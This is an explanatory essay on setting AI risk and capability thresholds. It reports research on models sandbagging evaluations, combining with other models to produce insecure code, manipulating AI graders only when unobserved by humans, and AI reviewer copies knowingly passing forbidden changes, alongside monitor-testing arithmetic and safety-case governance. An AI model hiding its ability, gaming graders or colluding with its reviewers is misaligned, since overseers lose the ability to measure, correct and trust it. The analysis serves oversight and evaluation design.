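*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can catch a model that hides its ability. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify which ones, first without training the models further and then with permission to do so.

The second team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, it flagged all three harmless models and missed one that was underperforming. A competent team with 160 hours of work could therefore be badly wrong. Its methods weren't necessarily worse than guessing, since tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average but one or none right 19% of the time.

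Training was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every underperforming model to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training before measuring ability, but warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically without being trained to.

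This result is useful to developers because a capability threshold depends only on the model's full score, not on why an earlier score was low. They could apply the method directly to the game clause, because evaluators can calculate the best response in each game and use it as a correct example. The method would be harder to apply to the deception clause, which has no answer key, and training a model on successful deceptions could create the ability the test is meant to measure. Training on one kind of task to reveal ability on another doesn't seem to solve this, since Taylor and colleagues found it ineffective.

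### One model or many copies

A threshold also has to specify what counts as the system. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that company thresholds often leave unclear whether they apply to a model's raw capability or to the model in its setting, including who is using it. The difference matters for every draft clause because notes kept between sessions can give a model a longer planning horizon, and access to a reviewer's past decisions can help it predict what the reviewer will miss.

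Several models together may have abilities that none has alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Jones and colleagues that combined a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had fewer. When asked to write insecure code, neither model succeeded more than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. An evaluator who tested each model separately would have found little cause for concern.

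Hammond and colleagues suggest that a group might also be able to plan further ahead than its members can individually. In reinforcement learning, for example, a component that only chooses the next action and one that only estimates future reward can together plan far ahead. They admit that the idea is speculative for groups of advanced agents, and at the time of writing they knew of no case in which such a group had developed goals or abilities of its own that posed an obvious risk. The experiment with two models is firmer evidence, but a person divided up the work.

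Under the deception clause, a trial counts only if the reviewer believes something false. This creates a further difficulty when the reviewer is a copy of the model being tested, because the copy could knowingly let a forbidden change through. Nobody would have deceived the reviewer, so the trial would count as a success for the safeguards. A developer that uses AI reviewers would therefore have to count every forbidden change that gets through, whether or not the reviewer was deceived.

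A model's behaviour can also depend on who it believes will review its work. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a small model that had read documents describing how to manipulate AI graders wrote film reviews to earn a high score. It tried to manipulate the grader in 4% of cases when it believed the grader was another model, but never when it believed the grader was a person. A test with human reviewers would have missed this behaviour.

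*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the whole system as its owner will set it up, over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. This is expensive, and agents from different companies may interact only after release. Hammond and colleagues note that developers would have to coordinate such tests despite commercial secrecy, and suggest that governments could help. At a minimum, a threshold clause could name the tools, the memory and the number of copies it covers, and require a new assessment when any of these changes substantially.

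### Fixed tests or argued cases

People who favour fixed tests worry most that a company, having spent heavily on a model, will dismiss an awkward result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore argues that developers should agree on clear capability thresholds while designing an evaluation rather than debate them while running it. A fixed test also lets outsiders check whether the company kept its commitments.

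Anthropic tried something close to this, but in explaining version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Longer studies didn't resolve the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

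Strategic behaviour is likely to be at least as ambiguous. A written safety case can combine several kinds of evidence when no single test is good enough. For its threshold on misaligned systems, Anthropic expects an early case to rely mainly on the limits of a model's abilities. As those limits become harder to establish, the case would also draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensities. Some of this evidence remains useful even if the model can tell when it is being tested. For example, a model without permission to change its successor's training code can't do so directly.

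An argued case depends on someone's judgement, which is its weakness. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to decide. Under its current policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on each risk report. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves important information out of the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic briefs regularly on its risk reports, can also request a public or private review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must publish their findings unless the review is private, but they can't veto a release.

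In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose starting from the harm instead. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In American aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Such a limit applies directly to what the public cares about and lets regulators treat different dangers consistently.

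Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise companies not to base decisions mainly on risk thresholds yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They also acknowledge that a fixed limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use an acceptable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They criticise companies for asking whether a capability could cause great harm without also asking how likely the harm is. The same criticism applies to Google's phrase "cannot rule out".

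Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model carries out serious sabotage unnoticed. The model does 100 sensitive jobs a year, and the developer thinks it would attempt sabotage in 1% of them, or about once a year. No more than 0.1% of attempts can then escape notice. To support that limit with 95% confidence, evaluators would need to test the monitor on about 3,000 realistic attempts, and it would have to catch every one. If the developer cut the number of sensitive jobs to ten a year, the limit would rise to 1% and about 300 attempts would be enough.

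This is the best argument for including use and access in a threshold, as Anthropic does, because a developer can reduce access more reliably than it can measure deception. The weakest assumption in the calculation is how often the model would attempt sabotage. If it would do so in 10% of sensitive jobs instead of 1%, the developer would need ten times as many clean trials, and nobody has a dependable way to estimate that rate for a system that may behave differently when tested.

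Fixed thresholds and written cases can be combined, because high and low scores deserve different treatment. A developer could commit in advance to stronger safeguards whenever a model reaches a fixed score, which would prevent the developer from explaining away a bad result. If a model scored below the cut-off, the developer would still have to make a written case before giving it sensitive access, and the low score would be only one piece of evidence in that case. This arrangement would produce more false alarms than relying on written cases alone, so companies would probably resist it. They would also have to decide who reads the case and what happens if the reader is not convinced.
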